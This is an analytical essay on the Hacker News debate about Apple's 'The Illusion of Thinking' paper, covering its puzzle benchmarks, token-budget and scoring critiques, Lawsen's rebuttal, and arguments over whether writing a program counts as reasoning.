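# The Hacker News debate over Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" paper

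## What Apple tested and how the paper reached Hacker News

In June 2025 six Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which reported that the leading reasoning models of the day failed completely on four logic puzzles once the puzzles passed a certain size. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A standard model starts its answer with the first token it writes, while a reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought first, in which it can try an approach, check it and turn back before answering. OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode work this way and beat standard models on many mathematics and programming tests. Some researchers saw them as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The paper's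 title suggested otherwise, and programmers argued over it that month in several threads on Hacker News, a discussion site.

### Why puzzles

Apple's researchers had two complaints about the usual mathematics tests. The first was what the field calls contamination. The problems and their solutions circulate on the web, and companies train their models on web text, so a correct answer may come from the training data. The second was that no one can make a competition problem slightly harder without changing something else about it.

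Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models and their standard counterparts the same number of tokens and compared them on three math test sets. The two kinds performed about equally on MATH-500. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American competition for school students, and their lead grew on the 2025 edition. Harder problems may reward longer thinking, or the newer problems may have leaked less into the training data. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, yet the models did worse on it. The researchers saw this as a possible sign of contamination, but the data could not settle the question.

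The experimenter can adjust a puzzle's difficulty by setting its size, N. The prompt contains all the rules, and a simple program can check every move of the answer. On the first day of the main Hacker News thread, the user curious_cat_163 called the choice of puzzles "very clever".

Others thought puzzles were an odd way to avoid contamination. The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, asked why anyone worried about contamination would pick famous puzzles whose solutions are certainly in the training data. In a later thread, bowsamic similarly complained that Apple had no method for showing that the puzzles were new to the models. The user roywiggins asked in reply whether it wasn't worse if a model had trained on the Tower of Hanoi and still couldn't solve it reliably, and bowsamic agreed that it was.

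That reply seems right but incomplete. Contamination raises scores on mathematics tests, and the scores that caused the debate here were zeros. But a success on a small puzzle is still little evidence of reasoning, since the model may be reciting a solution from its training data.

### The four puzzles

In the **Tower of Hanoi**, N disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, largest at the bottom. The solver has to shift the whole stack to the third peg, moving one top disk at a time and never putting a disk on a smaller one. The models had to write out the complete sequence of moves, the move list, with three numbers for each move: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it lands on. Pegs count from 0 and disk 1 is the smallest. The prompt gave this solution for three disks as its example:

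```
moves = [[1, 0, 2], [2, 0, 1], [1, 2, 1], [3, 0, 2],
         [1, 1, 0], [2, 1, 2], [1, 0, 2]]
```

The first three moves put disks 1 and 2 on the middle peg. The fourth moves disk 3 to its destination, and the last three move disks 1 and 2 on top of it. The solution for N disks follows the same pattern. The N − 1 smaller disks move aside, the largest moves once, and the smaller disks then move on top of it. If M(N) is the smallest number of moves, then M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, and since one disk needs one move, M(N) = 2^N − 1.

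Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three disks take 7 moves, five take 31, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Apple's original experiment went up to twenty disks, which take over a million moves, though a later revision of the paper stops at twelve.

**Checker Jumping** starts with N red checkers on the left of a line, N blue ones on the right and one empty space between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. A checker may slide forward into the empty space or jump forward into it over a single checker of the other colour, but it may never move backward. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves, or 24 for four checkers of each colour. Each of the 2N checkers has to travel N + 1 places, so the total distance is 2N(N + 1). Each red checker has to pass each blue one, which takes N^2 jumps of two places each. Slides cover the remaining 2N places, so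 the total is N^2 + 2N moves, which equals (N + 1)^2 − 1.

**River Crossing** is related to the missionaries-and-cannibals problem. N actors and their N agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for N up to 3 and three for larger N, and it cannot cross empty. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 crossings.

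In **Blocks World**, the solver rearranges lettered blocks by moving only the top block of a stack. Apple split N blocks between two stacks, left a third position free as workspace, and asked for a single stack that interleaves the two. With four blocks, the stacks A-B and C-D (bottom to top) must become D-B-C-A.

N means something different in each puzzle. The number of moves grows exponentially with N in the Tower of Hanoi, quadratically in Checker Jumping, and roughly linearly in the other two, so ten disks take far more moves than ten blocks.

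### The set-up

Apple mainly compared two matched pairs of models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, the standard model that shares its underlying network. Any gap within a pair should come from the reasoning training and the extra tokens, not from differences in model size or pretraining data. Apple also tested a smaller model distilled from R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings. OpenAI does not reveal o3-mini's chain of thought, so the researchers could score its answers and count its tokens but not examine its reasoning.

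The Claude and DeepSeek models had an output budget of 64,000 tokens per run. Each model got 25 attempts at each size of each puzzle and could not write and run a program. A script extracted the list of moves from the response, and a simulator played them in order, checking that each was legal. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, it checked that the named disk was on top of its peg and would not land on a smaller one. It then compared the final position with the goal. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping did not have to be the shortest possible, but a single illegal move counted as failure.

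A model that scores zero in only 25 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence. Continued zeros at every larger size are therefore stronger evidence of a real collapse than any single zero.

### What the models did

Shojaee and colleagues divide the results into three regimes. On easy puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or slightly better, and used far fewer tokens. On medium-difficulty puzzles, the reasoning models had a clear advantage. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, which the researchers call collapse.

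In the Tower of Hanoi, the easy range was roughly one to three disks and the medium range four to seven. Models collapsed at about eight, though the exact point varied. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts and collapsed at nine. Thinking did help. In the thread on Gary Marcus's first essay about the paper, the user golol read Apple's opening chart as showing that Claude failed at a complexity of about three without thinking and about seven with it, and called that "a massive improvement". The move list roughly doubles with each disk, so a seven-disk solution is about eighteen times as long as a three-disk one.

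The models did much worse on River Crossing. They mostly failed from N = 3 onwards, a puzzle of 11 moves, while Claude was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. The number of moves alone therefore can't explain the failures. On Checker Jumping, performance collapsed at around N = 4, or 24 moves. In Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 kept solving puzzles until N = 30.

River Crossing with three pairs takes eleven moves, which is not trivial for people either. The user gjm11 tried it by hand, made a mistake, and lacked the patience to find the error. gjm11 guessed that their chance of solving it had been about two thirds.

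As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more thinking tokens, the tokens that come before the final answer. Near the point of collapse they began to write fewer, although the puzzles were getting harder and most of the output budget was unused. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues infer a basic limit on how much extra thinking can help such models. That is a fairly strong interpretation, because a falling token count shows that the models stopped early but not why. IshKebab, in the same thread as golol, wrote that people knew about the "giving up" before Apple's paper.

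The simulator also recorded where each answer first went wrong. The first illegal move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. In River Crossing with three pairs, it could come as early as move 4 of 11. Some runs with twelve disks failed before move 50, while runs with ten got past 100, which is not what one would expect from a model steadily carrying out one procedure. On average, the reasoning models got further than the standard ones before their first mistake, but past the point of collapse the standard models sometimes lasted longer. Supplying the solution procedure in the prompt barely changed where the models collapsed.

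Claude and DeepSeek-R1 expose their chains of thought, and Apple's researchers searched Claude's for complete candidate solutions. On easy puzzles, Claude tended to produce a correct solution early and then go on to wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the correct solution came late, after many wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, no correct solution appeared.

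In one transcript in the appendix, Claude works on River Crossing with only two pairs. It rejects several legal moves as violations. On the third crossing of its final attempt, an actor ends up with the other agent, but Claude misses this violation and declares the solution correct. In another transcript, meant to illustrate overthinking, Claude solves the two-disk Tower of Hanoi in three moves and then rechecks the same answer repeatedly. Part of that rechecking concerns an apparent typo in the statement of the goal, which slightly weakens the example.

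Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing was much harder for the models than the Tower of Hanoi because the web contains few worked examples of it with more than two pairs, so the models had little to learn from. This explanation is in tension with their reason for using puzzles, which was to avoid the influence of training data. It is also untested. In the thread on Marcus's first essay, the user no_op listed ways to check it: search the training data and see whether rarer puzzles go with worse scores, try games invented for the purpose, or examine the network's internals as it runs. Apple did none of these, and no_op thought that people were "way out ahead of the evidence" in treating the suggestion as fact.

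### The threads on Hacker News

Hacker News belongs to Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in start-ups, and most of its users are programmers or work with them. Any user can submit a link. Other users vote it up, each vote adds a point, and the link's points and age determine its rank on the front page. Each submission has a comment thread in which replies appear below the comment they answer, so one long exchange can fill much of the page even if it has little to do with the linked article. A moderator, who posts as dang, links related threads and asks people to follow the site's rules. He did both in the thread on Marcus's second essay, where he asked a commenter to argue "without name-calling or swipes".

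The paper drew attention partly because it came from Apple. The user nantersand called the results the sort of thing an undergraduate might write up as a side project, and thought nobody would be mentioning them if they had come from elsewhere. threeseed replied that co-author Samy Bengio had also co-written Torch, a widely used machine-learning library. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was also unexcited, though less harsh, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He had skimmed the paper and saw it as a more thorough version of the trick questions people already used to expose the failings of language models.

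Commentators intensified the debate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called the paper "pretty devastating" to large language models, and he responded to seven objections in a second essay. Steven Sinofsky, the former head of Microsoft's Windows division, wrote a longer reflection, and the thread under it soon turned to whether people should describe language models in human terms at all. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the experiment. The user diimdeep posted Lawsen's paper under Sinofsky's essay, and avsteele posted it under Marcus's second essay as the best critique available. A rebuttal to Lawsen soon followed, and gjm11 evaluated both.

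| Date (June 2025) | What people were discussing | Position | Response on Hacker News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Apple's paper | Reasoning models collapse past a certain puzzle size | 269 comments |
| First half of June | Marcus, "A Knockout Blow for LLMs?" | Backs the paper | 81 points, 48 comments |
| First half of June | Sinofsky, "Thoughts on This Important Paper" | Welcomes the paper, warns against treating AI as human | 56 points |
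| June | Goedecke's blog post | Puzzles are a poor test of reasoning | A discussion that Goedecke links from the post |
| 10 June (date of the paper) | Lawsen's rebuttal | The experiment's design explains the collapse | Links and arguments in several threads |
| By 15 June | Marcus, "Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper" | Answers the critics | 343 points |

The comment counts are those dang gave in mid-June, and the point totals are from early 2026. Goedecke found the Reddit comments on his post noticeably better than those on Hacker News.

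These numbers come from people who chose to visit the site, open a thread, and vote or comment, so they are not a survey. Participants disagreed about which way this skews the result. Under Sinofsky's essay, imiric argued that many members work for or own AI companies and so have a stake in the optimistic story. Under Marcus's second essay, hellohello2 argued that most users are programmers, who dislike the idea that a machine could replace their skills and so vote for posts arguing that it can't.

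## Output length, scoring and unsolvable puzzles

Alex Lawsen wrote the rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's language model Claude Opus. According to a footnote, the idea and experiments were Lawsen's, and Claude deserved to be first author but the preprint server's rules forbid it. Lawsen later called the paper a joke that contained errors, but by then many readers had taken it for serious research. Some of its carelessness is easy to spot. The acknowledgements thank readers for pointing out unmatched parentheses, and the reference list gives Apple's paper the catalogue number of the DeepSeek-R1 paper. The rebuttal still contains good arguments, and Apple later removed the puzzles that one of them concerned.

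### Running out of tokens

Even reasoning models may have failed on the larger puzzles because they ran out of output tokens. Willison read the result this way. In the main thread, danck suggested that a bigger token budget would let the models handle harder puzzles.

A move such as [1, 0, 2] takes about 10 tokens, which Lawsen verified with OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Claude and DeepSeek split text somewhat differently, so the figure is approximate for them. The list of 2^N − 1 moves for N disks therefore takes about 10(2^N − 1) tokens. Apple also told the models in its prompt to include the complete list whenever they explored a solution in their thoughts, so a model that followed this instruction would write the list at least twice.

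| Disks | Moves | Tokens, list written once | Tokens, list written twice | Tokens, whole list rewritten after every move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2,540 | 81,280 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 | 326,400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 | 5.2 million |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 | 21 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 | 336 million |

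An output budget of 64,000 tokens has room for one copy of the move list for up to twelve disks, or two copies for up to eleven. Apple's original tests with thirteen to twenty disks were therefore impossible as posed, so the zero scores there are not evidence about reasoning. At eight disks, where the models' accuracy was collapsing, two copies use only 8% of the budget. A model could spend 250 tokens on each of those moves, enough to write out all three pegs and check them every time. The commenter TIcomPOCL made a similar point from Apple's chart, where the models used at most about 20,000 thinking tokens before the decline.

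The last column of the table comes from the rebuttal's first version, which assumed that a model had to rewrite the whole list of moves after every move. For M moves that takes 10(1 + 2 + … + M) = 5M(M + 1) tokens, or roughly 5 × 4^N. On this estimate the budget runs out between six and seven disks, close to the observed collapse. The abstract of that version, titled *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, therefore stated that the Hanoi tests "systematically exceed" the output limits at the points of failure.

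On Hacker News, gjm11 objected that Apple's format didn't seem to require this, and that there was "something fishy" about the rebuttal's table of token counts. gjm11 credited a reply to the rebuttal with catching this, but thought the reply got nearly everything else wrong. Apple's results also rule out the estimate, because DeepSeek-R1 solved some of the eight-disk puzzles, which by that estimate would have taken 326,400 tokens.

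In the corrected version, Lawsen uses the linear estimate and claims in the abstract only that the tests "risk exceeding" the limits. Claude's own draft had assumed linear growth, and Lawsen attributes the mistake to a human who had reviewed a draft. Lawsen also concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, well short of the limit, but still defends the conclusion, now arguing that the models chose to stop early.

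In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output length explained the models' failures. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution in stages, so no single answer had to be long. The models still had trouble at around eight disks.

### Stopping on purpose

In the thread on Marcus's second essay, ummonk wrote that a smart human given such a task would say "that's too much" rather than hand in a faulty answer. thomasahle replied that the models had done exactly that, writing the first 100 steps, explaining that the full list was too long and describing how to finish it, and that Apple had marked them wrong. The evidence was a Twitter post quoting a model that offered to explain its approach "rather than listing all 32,767 moves individually".

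sponnath accepted that this could be the right answer but thought the model had failed the task regardless. Elsewhere in the thread jsnell gave the same account of the models' behaviour, and godelski compared it to a student who is asked to solve an equation and hands in the general form. Such an answer, godelski wrote, is "incomplete".

Who is right depends on the size of the puzzle. The solution for fifteen disks has 32,767 moves and needs about five times the output budget, so declining to write it was the only sensible response. At eight or ten disks the list fits easily, but a model may still misjudge whether it does. When Goedecke gave DeepSeek-R1 a ten-disk puzzle, the model wrote early in its chain of thought that generating all 1,023 moves manually was "impossible", although they would have filled about a sixth of Apple's budget. This case fits Lawsen's suggestion that models are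 poorly calibrated about how much they can write.

The idea that models stopped on purpose doesn't fit Apple's record of first errors. Such a model would leave a short list of legal moves, but the eight-disk answers typically contained an illegal move about 500 tokens into the list. Shojaee and colleagues make this argument in the revised version of their paper, and it seems decisive for puzzles of that size. It is less decisive for larger ones, because Apple's failure plots show where the first error occurred, not how often a model declined to continue.

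The stopping behaviour may, however, explain why thinking tokens drop on larger puzzles. According to the Twitter post, above about seven disks Claude no longer worked through the moves in its thoughts. It stated the problem and the algorithm, then wrote out the answer. If a model lists every move in its thoughts on small puzzles, its thinking tokens rise with N, then drop once it skips that step. Such a curve can occur without a basic limit on thinking. Skipping the step would also make mistakes more likely, since the model then writes hundreds of moves without having worked them out first.

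This is a guess, but Apple could have checked it by comparing runs with and without a worked list in the thoughts. The essay *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* similarly criticises the paper for choosing the more exciting hypothesis over mundane explanations.

### Errors that add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and it can't take a move back. It then gets T moves right in a row with probability p^T. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, so for an even chance of solving it, p^255 has to equal 0.5. That makes p about 0.9973, which allows one mistake in about 370 moves.

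Lawsen gives the same formula for tokens. At 99.99% accuracy per token, the chance of 10,000 correct tokens in a row is under 37%. Lawsen criticises the formula for assuming that models can't recognise their limits and adapt. That criticism works for the chain of thought, where a model can go back and fix a mistake, but it is weaker for the final list, where a single illegal move meant failure.

Under this formula, accuracy can collapse without any sudden loss of ability, as DeepSeek-R1's may have at nine disks. Each added disk roughly doubles the list of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. R1's 18.2% at eight disks would correspond to about 43% at seven and 3% at nine, and a model with a 3% success rate would score zero in 25 attempts almost half the time.

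However, a constant error rate can't fully explain the results. If the first mistake with eight disks typically comes at move 40 or 50, the model is getting about 2% of its moves wrong. At that rate it would fail nearly half of all five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, but Claude solved almost all of them. Accuracy per move seems to fall as the puzzle grows. One reason could be that the model shifts from working through the moves to simply writing them down.

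Some commenters blamed the models' failures on random sampling. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At a temperature of 1, which Apple used, the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, while at 0 it always takes the most probable one. In the thread on Goedecke's post, codeflo argued that motivated second-graders could solve the ten-disk Hanoi puzzle by repeating three steps: make the one legal move between pegs A and B, then the one between A and C, then the one between B and C. vidarh invited codeflo to try it with children while randomly overruling their most confident answers. mannykannot, who had defended the Hanoi test, conceded that the paper should perhaps have justified its choice of temperature.

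Shojaee and colleagues responded in their revised version by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. It collapsed at eight disks, one disk sooner than with random sampling. This rules out, at least for R1, vidarh's explanation that the models failed merely because random sampling kept picking something other than their top choice.

The test at temperature 0 does not rule out accumulated mistakes as the cause. The most probable token can also be wrong, and p^T falls just as fast whether an error comes from a random draw or from the model's own probabilities. The test also does not show that randomness helps. Repeated runs on the same puzzle at temperature 0 are nearly identical, so several failures provide little more evidence than one.

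Rearranging the formula gives the number of moves a model can make with an even chance of no mistake, which is about 0.69/(1 − p). At 99% accuracy per move that is 69 moves, and at 99.9% it is 693. Small improvements in accuracy therefore allow much longer solutions, although in the Tower of Hanoi ten times as many moves is enough for only about three more disks.

Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues (2025) centered *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* on this relation. To test carrying out a plan separately from finding one, they gave models the plan and all the facts, and had them look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, and models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes. Thinking before answering reduced that effect, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

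That supports one reading of Apple's results, that the models know the Hanoi procedure but fail to execute it. It would also explain why supplying the procedure in the prompt barely helped. But it can't fully explain the first error in each answer, because no mistake came before it.

### Asking for the shortest solution

Lawsen found that the Blocks World prompt asked for "the minimum sequence of moves", while the simulator Apple used for scoring accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal. The difference matters in principle because a solver can find a nearly shortest solution quickly, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every large case.

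Apple's four-block example, in which the stacks A-B and C-D become D-B-C-A, shows the difference on a small scale. A natural start is to move B and then A to the free position, which leads to an eight-move solution. Moving B onto D, then A to the free position, then B onto A leads to a solution that takes seven moves. Apple's simulator would accept either answer, but a model that took the prompt literally might reject the eight-move answer and keep searching.

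It is unclear how much this hurt the models' performance. The NP-hardness result applies to arbitrary arrangements of blocks, but Apple's all follow one pattern, which a short procedure may be able to solve. DeepSeek-R1 also solved Blocks World at much larger values of N than the other puzzles. The Checker Jumping prompt contains the same wording, but it is harmless there because the ban on moving backward gives every solution the same length.

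### River Crossing without a solution

Apple's River Crossing tests mistakenly included unsolvable puzzles and scored them as failures. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three. Lawsen noticed the mistake and cited a published proof that the crossing is impossible, though a short argument is enough to show it.

Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be beside their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The boat carries three people, so at most three agents can be on the far bank when agents first arrive there. To bring the boat back, either all those agents return, which undoes the progress, or one complete pair does, which leaves at most two agents across. From then on, the boat can bring one pair over and must take one pair back. The only way out of this loop is for all the remaining agents to cross together, which is possible with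 five pairs because only three agents remain, but not with six, because four remain.

Lawsen also writes that the models scored zero for correctly recognising unsolvable problems, but he quotes no answer in which a model did so. More importantly, the models were already failing River Crossing at three pairs. gjm11 pointed this out on Hacker News, as did TIcomPOCL, who wrote that impossibility therefore couldn't explain the results. Shojaee and colleagues later gave the same reply in their revised version, where they dropped River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs.

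The unsolvable puzzles weaken the claim about falling effort, because a model that writes less about them isn't necessarily giving up too soon.

gjm11 thought the rebuttal's most glaring weakness was that it dealt almost entirely with the Tower of Hanoi. It could have argued that the other puzzles need a long search for which the models lacked the tokens, but it never estimated the length of one. For three pairs the estimate is easy. All three agents are on the left bank, with the actors in any of eight arrangements, or all three are on the right, with eight more, or the pairs are split between the banks in one of six ways. That makes 22 arrangements, or 44 counting the position of the boat. From each there are at most 21 ways to fill a two-person boat, so a solver who tried everything would check fewer than 1,000 crossings. At 50 tokens a check, the whole search fits within the output budget.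 Lack of room doesn't explain this failure, and neither does impossibility.

The revised paper is also more careful elsewhere. It changes "zero" accuracy to "near-zero". It stops at twelve disks and illustrates the models' inconsistency by comparing first errors at twelve and ten disks, where the first version compared fifteen and eight. A model that follows the prompt and writes the list twice will still run out of tokens at twelve disks.

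Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also reran River Crossing using only solvable cases, and their models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles of that size are easy, so this doesn't completely reverse Apple's result. They need a boat that holds at least four people, which lets two pairs cross and one pair bring the boat back, and the solver repeats this until everyone is over. Three pairs with a two-person boat can't cross by repeating a routine like this, and at one point two people have to go back together, which looks like undoing progress.

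## Whether writing a program counts as reasoning

Two results hold after the corrections to Apple's experiment: the models failed at about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi and at three pairs in River Crossing. Hacker News users interpreted these failures differently, partly because they disagreed about what a model must do unaided to count as reasoning. In the main thread, nialv7 complained that the paper examines whether models are capable of "generalizable reasoning" without defining it, and wanted a definition that humans demonstrably meet. crvdgc took the phrase to mean finding a method for a puzzle and thus being able to carry it out at any size.

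Finding a method is a different ability from carrying it out a thousand times without a mistake, and a model that writes a program only needs to find the method.

### A program in place of the list

For the Tower of Hanoi, the method fits in a few lines. This function, in the programming language Lua, prints the full solution for fifteen disks:

```lua
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
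  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print(n, from, to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end
hanoi(15, 0, 2, 1)
```

The two inner calls move the smaller disks aside and then back on top, and the line between them prints the largest disk's move. The output starts like this (disk, old peg, new peg):

```
1  0  2
2  0  1
1  2  1
3  0  2
1  1  0
2  1  2
1  0  2
4  0  1
```

The list continues for another 32,759 moves, which makes it far too long for the output budget, while the function takes roughly a hundred tokens. Going from 15 disks to 20 makes the list 32 times as long without lengthening the function.

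thomasahle argued in the main thread that any of the models could have solved all four puzzles perfectly if Apple had let them write code. Lawsen tried this for the Tower of Hanoi, asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 for a Lua function that prints the fifteen-disk solution. The rebuttal reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens but gives no percentage, and a footnote concedes that the budget allowed too few trials for proper statistics.

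More trials wouldn't have helped much, because the same function solves the Tower of Hanoi with three disks or fifteen. A correct program for fifteen disks is no harder to write than one for three. The test shows that the models can produce the algorithm, which hardly anyone had doubted.

ForHackernews parodied the rebuttal in a thread about it, describing an imaginary study of seventh graders who can't derive the Pythagorean theorem. Given access to Google, most produce it, which supposedly demonstrates their "intact reasoning capabilities". xienze made the same complaint in the thread on Marcus's second essay, arguing that a model that "wrote" a Hanoi program had really pasted one from its training data.

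DiogenesKynikos replied that models usually got the code right even for niche problems whose answers a web search would not find. xienze suspected that such code merely combines familiar pieces, such as a linked list and a sorting rule. DiogenesKynikos considered that successful generalisation, "also called 'understanding' by laypeople". By then the two mostly agreed about what the models do and were arguing about what to call it. xienze's objection is much stronger for the Tower of Hanoi than for code in general, because the puzzle is a stock example in programming courses.

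### The exam and the Chinese room

In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues responded to critics who said the models should be allowed to use tools. They write that programs for these puzzles probably exist in the training data, so letting models use them would not show whether a model understands a problem or can work through its steps. They compare the critics to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software gives the answer instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands.

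Marcus used nearly the same example in his second essay. In the passage thomasahle quoted in the thread, Marcus grants that models can download the right code but thinks this helps less with new problems if they don't understand it. thomasahle objected to the word "downloading", since the models write the code themselves, and argued that a student who wrote a general program for differentiation during the exam would obviously understand differentiation. autobodie wasn't convinced, at least if the student could consult notes even a fraction of the size of a language model.

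The exam analogy fits a student who runs existing software, which they can do without understanding the method. Writing a program requires that understanding, because the writer has to spell out what happens in every case. But anyone can reproduce a famous program from memory, just as they can recite a proof. A correct program is therefore good evidence of understanding only if the writer is unlikely to have memorised it, and a model has very likely memorised a program for the Tower of Hanoi.

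Shojaee and colleagues at Apple also appeal to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, so well that people outside take them for a speaker. The researchers conclude that one can use tools effectively without understanding the problem. But the person in the room follows written rules step by step, which is what the Hanoi test asks for. The argument therefore counts against Apple's own test at least as much as Lawsen's, because if Searle is right, a model that wrote out all 1,023 moves for ten disks wouldn't have shown understanding either.

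Their last argument is better than the others. They say a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps can't be expected to write complex code or coordinate several tools. RugnirViking argued similarly in the same thread that solving a new problem with tools means working in order, noticing mistakes and backtracking.

### River Crossing with Python

In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan of the drug company Pfizer looked at how models behave when they have tools. They attribute Apple's results to an "agentic gap", meaning that the models could reason but had no means of acting on their reasoning.

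Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed to get five pairs across the river in a three-person boat. In some runs, it wrongly answered that the puzzle was "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and the standard model GPT-4o solved it. They typically wrote a breadth-first search, a program that lists every arrangement reachable in one crossing, then in two, and so on until it reaches the goal.

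With twenty pairs and a four-person boat, there are too many arrangements to list. GPT-4o wrote a program for a plausible but wrong plan and returned the invalid result. o4-mini also started with a wrong plan, but it simulated it, and when the simulation failed, it switched to a plan that keeps each pair together, which worked.

The evidence is thin because Khan and colleagues rely on a few chat transcripts. Their three-pair puzzle also used a three-person boat, while Apple's held two, so they didn't retest the smallest case on which the models Apple tested failed. Still, the comparison supports RugnirViking's argument. Both models had the same tool, and only the one that checked its plan succeeded. The final routine may well have come from training data, but o4-mini had to test its own first plan to detect the error in it.

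### Memory or reasoning

bowsamic's complaint that nothing showed the puzzles to be new to the models applies to the revised paper too. Shojaee and colleagues still write in the main text that their puzzles avoid contamination, while their reply about tools says that solutions are likely in the training data. Workaccount2 thought the appeal to training data left models in "an impossible position": critics put right answers down to memory and wrong ones down to an inability to reason.

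Jensson replied in that thread that a model may both remember many things vaguely and be unable to repair a faulty memory by reasoning. The view is coherent, but it needs a test that could show it is wrong.

One such test is to change the wording. travisjungroth made up a problem about Kwomps, which can zark but can't plimf, and two other groups with different skills. The model correctly chose a group and a method for a job that needed plimfing. It can't have memorised those words, although firesteelrain pointed out that the problem comes down to a small truth table. An experimenter could disguise the Tower of Hanoi in the same way.

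Another option is to change the rules, for example by banning moves directly between the two outer pegs. To shift N disks, the solver then moves the smaller ones to the far peg, the largest to the middle, the smaller ones back, the largest to the far peg, and the smaller ones on top of it. This takes M(N) = 3M(N − 1) + 2 moves, or 3^N − 1. The Lua function above would break the new rule on its first move. A model that understood the method would write a function that calls itself three times instead of twice. This variant also has published solutions, so a careful experimenter would combine several changes.

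If the models succeed by recall, both changes should sharply lower their accuracy, even on small puzzles. If they instead struggle to carry out long procedures, the changes should have little effect, and accuracy should depend heavily on the length of the solution. Neither Apple nor Lawsen ran such tests.

### Following a supplied procedure

Apple ran one experiment that separates finding a method from carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues added a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt in pseudocode, an informal notation for programs, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers had expected an improvement, since following a procedure should take far less computation than inventing one.

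Goedecke did not find this surprising, because the models already know the procedure from training. In response to that kind of criticism, Apple's researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which seems less familiar to the models. They again saw no meaningful improvement and inferred that the models have a general weakness in executing logical steps.

The two procedures are very different, however. The Hanoi pseudocode is essentially the Lua function above and dictates every move. It does demand some bookkeeping, because the function keeps calling itself and the model has to remember up to N unfinished calls. The Checker Jumping pseudocode, in condensed form, amounts to this:

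```
for each position on the board, from left to right:
    if it holds a red checker, try moving it right by 1, then by 2
    if it holds a blue checker, try moving it left by 1, then by 2
if nothing leads to the goal, report that there is no solution
```

A note includes an instruction for the model to backtrack, undoing moves that don't lead to a solution and trying others. This instruction describes a search and adds little to the rules of the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues describe the task as "requiring only execution rather than problem-solving and solution discovery", but the model would still have to discover the solution by searching.

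A person can count the work by hand. At most one red and one blue checker can move at any time, and the procedure always tries the red one first.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves in the solution | Moves the search makes | Moves it has to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | 36 | 21 |
| 4 | 24 | 90 | 66 |

At four checkers of each colour, around where the models collapsed, nearly three quarters of the ninety moves lead to dead ends. All ninety would still fit easily in the output budget, so the dead ends don't excuse the failure, but the task is much harder than copying out 24 prescribed moves.

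Checker Jumping has a procedure that would be a fairer counterpart to the Hanoi one. With four checkers of each colour, the solution is one red move, then two blue, three red, four blue, four red, four blue, three red, two blue and one red. Each colour never has more than one legal move, so this sequence determines every step. Apple didn't test this procedure, so the Hanoi experiment is decent evidence that models struggle to execute a method they are given, and the Checker Jumping experiment adds little to it.

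### Patience, paper and people

Apple didn't test whether people would do any better on the puzzles, an omission that Khan and colleagues also criticise. In the main thread, thomasahle compared the puzzles to multiplying two 20-digit numbers, which most humans can't do either, and described trying it once with pen and paper and repeatedly making mistakes. Jensson answered that people designed missiles and jet aircraft before they had computers, by taking more time, inventing better strategies and using more paper.

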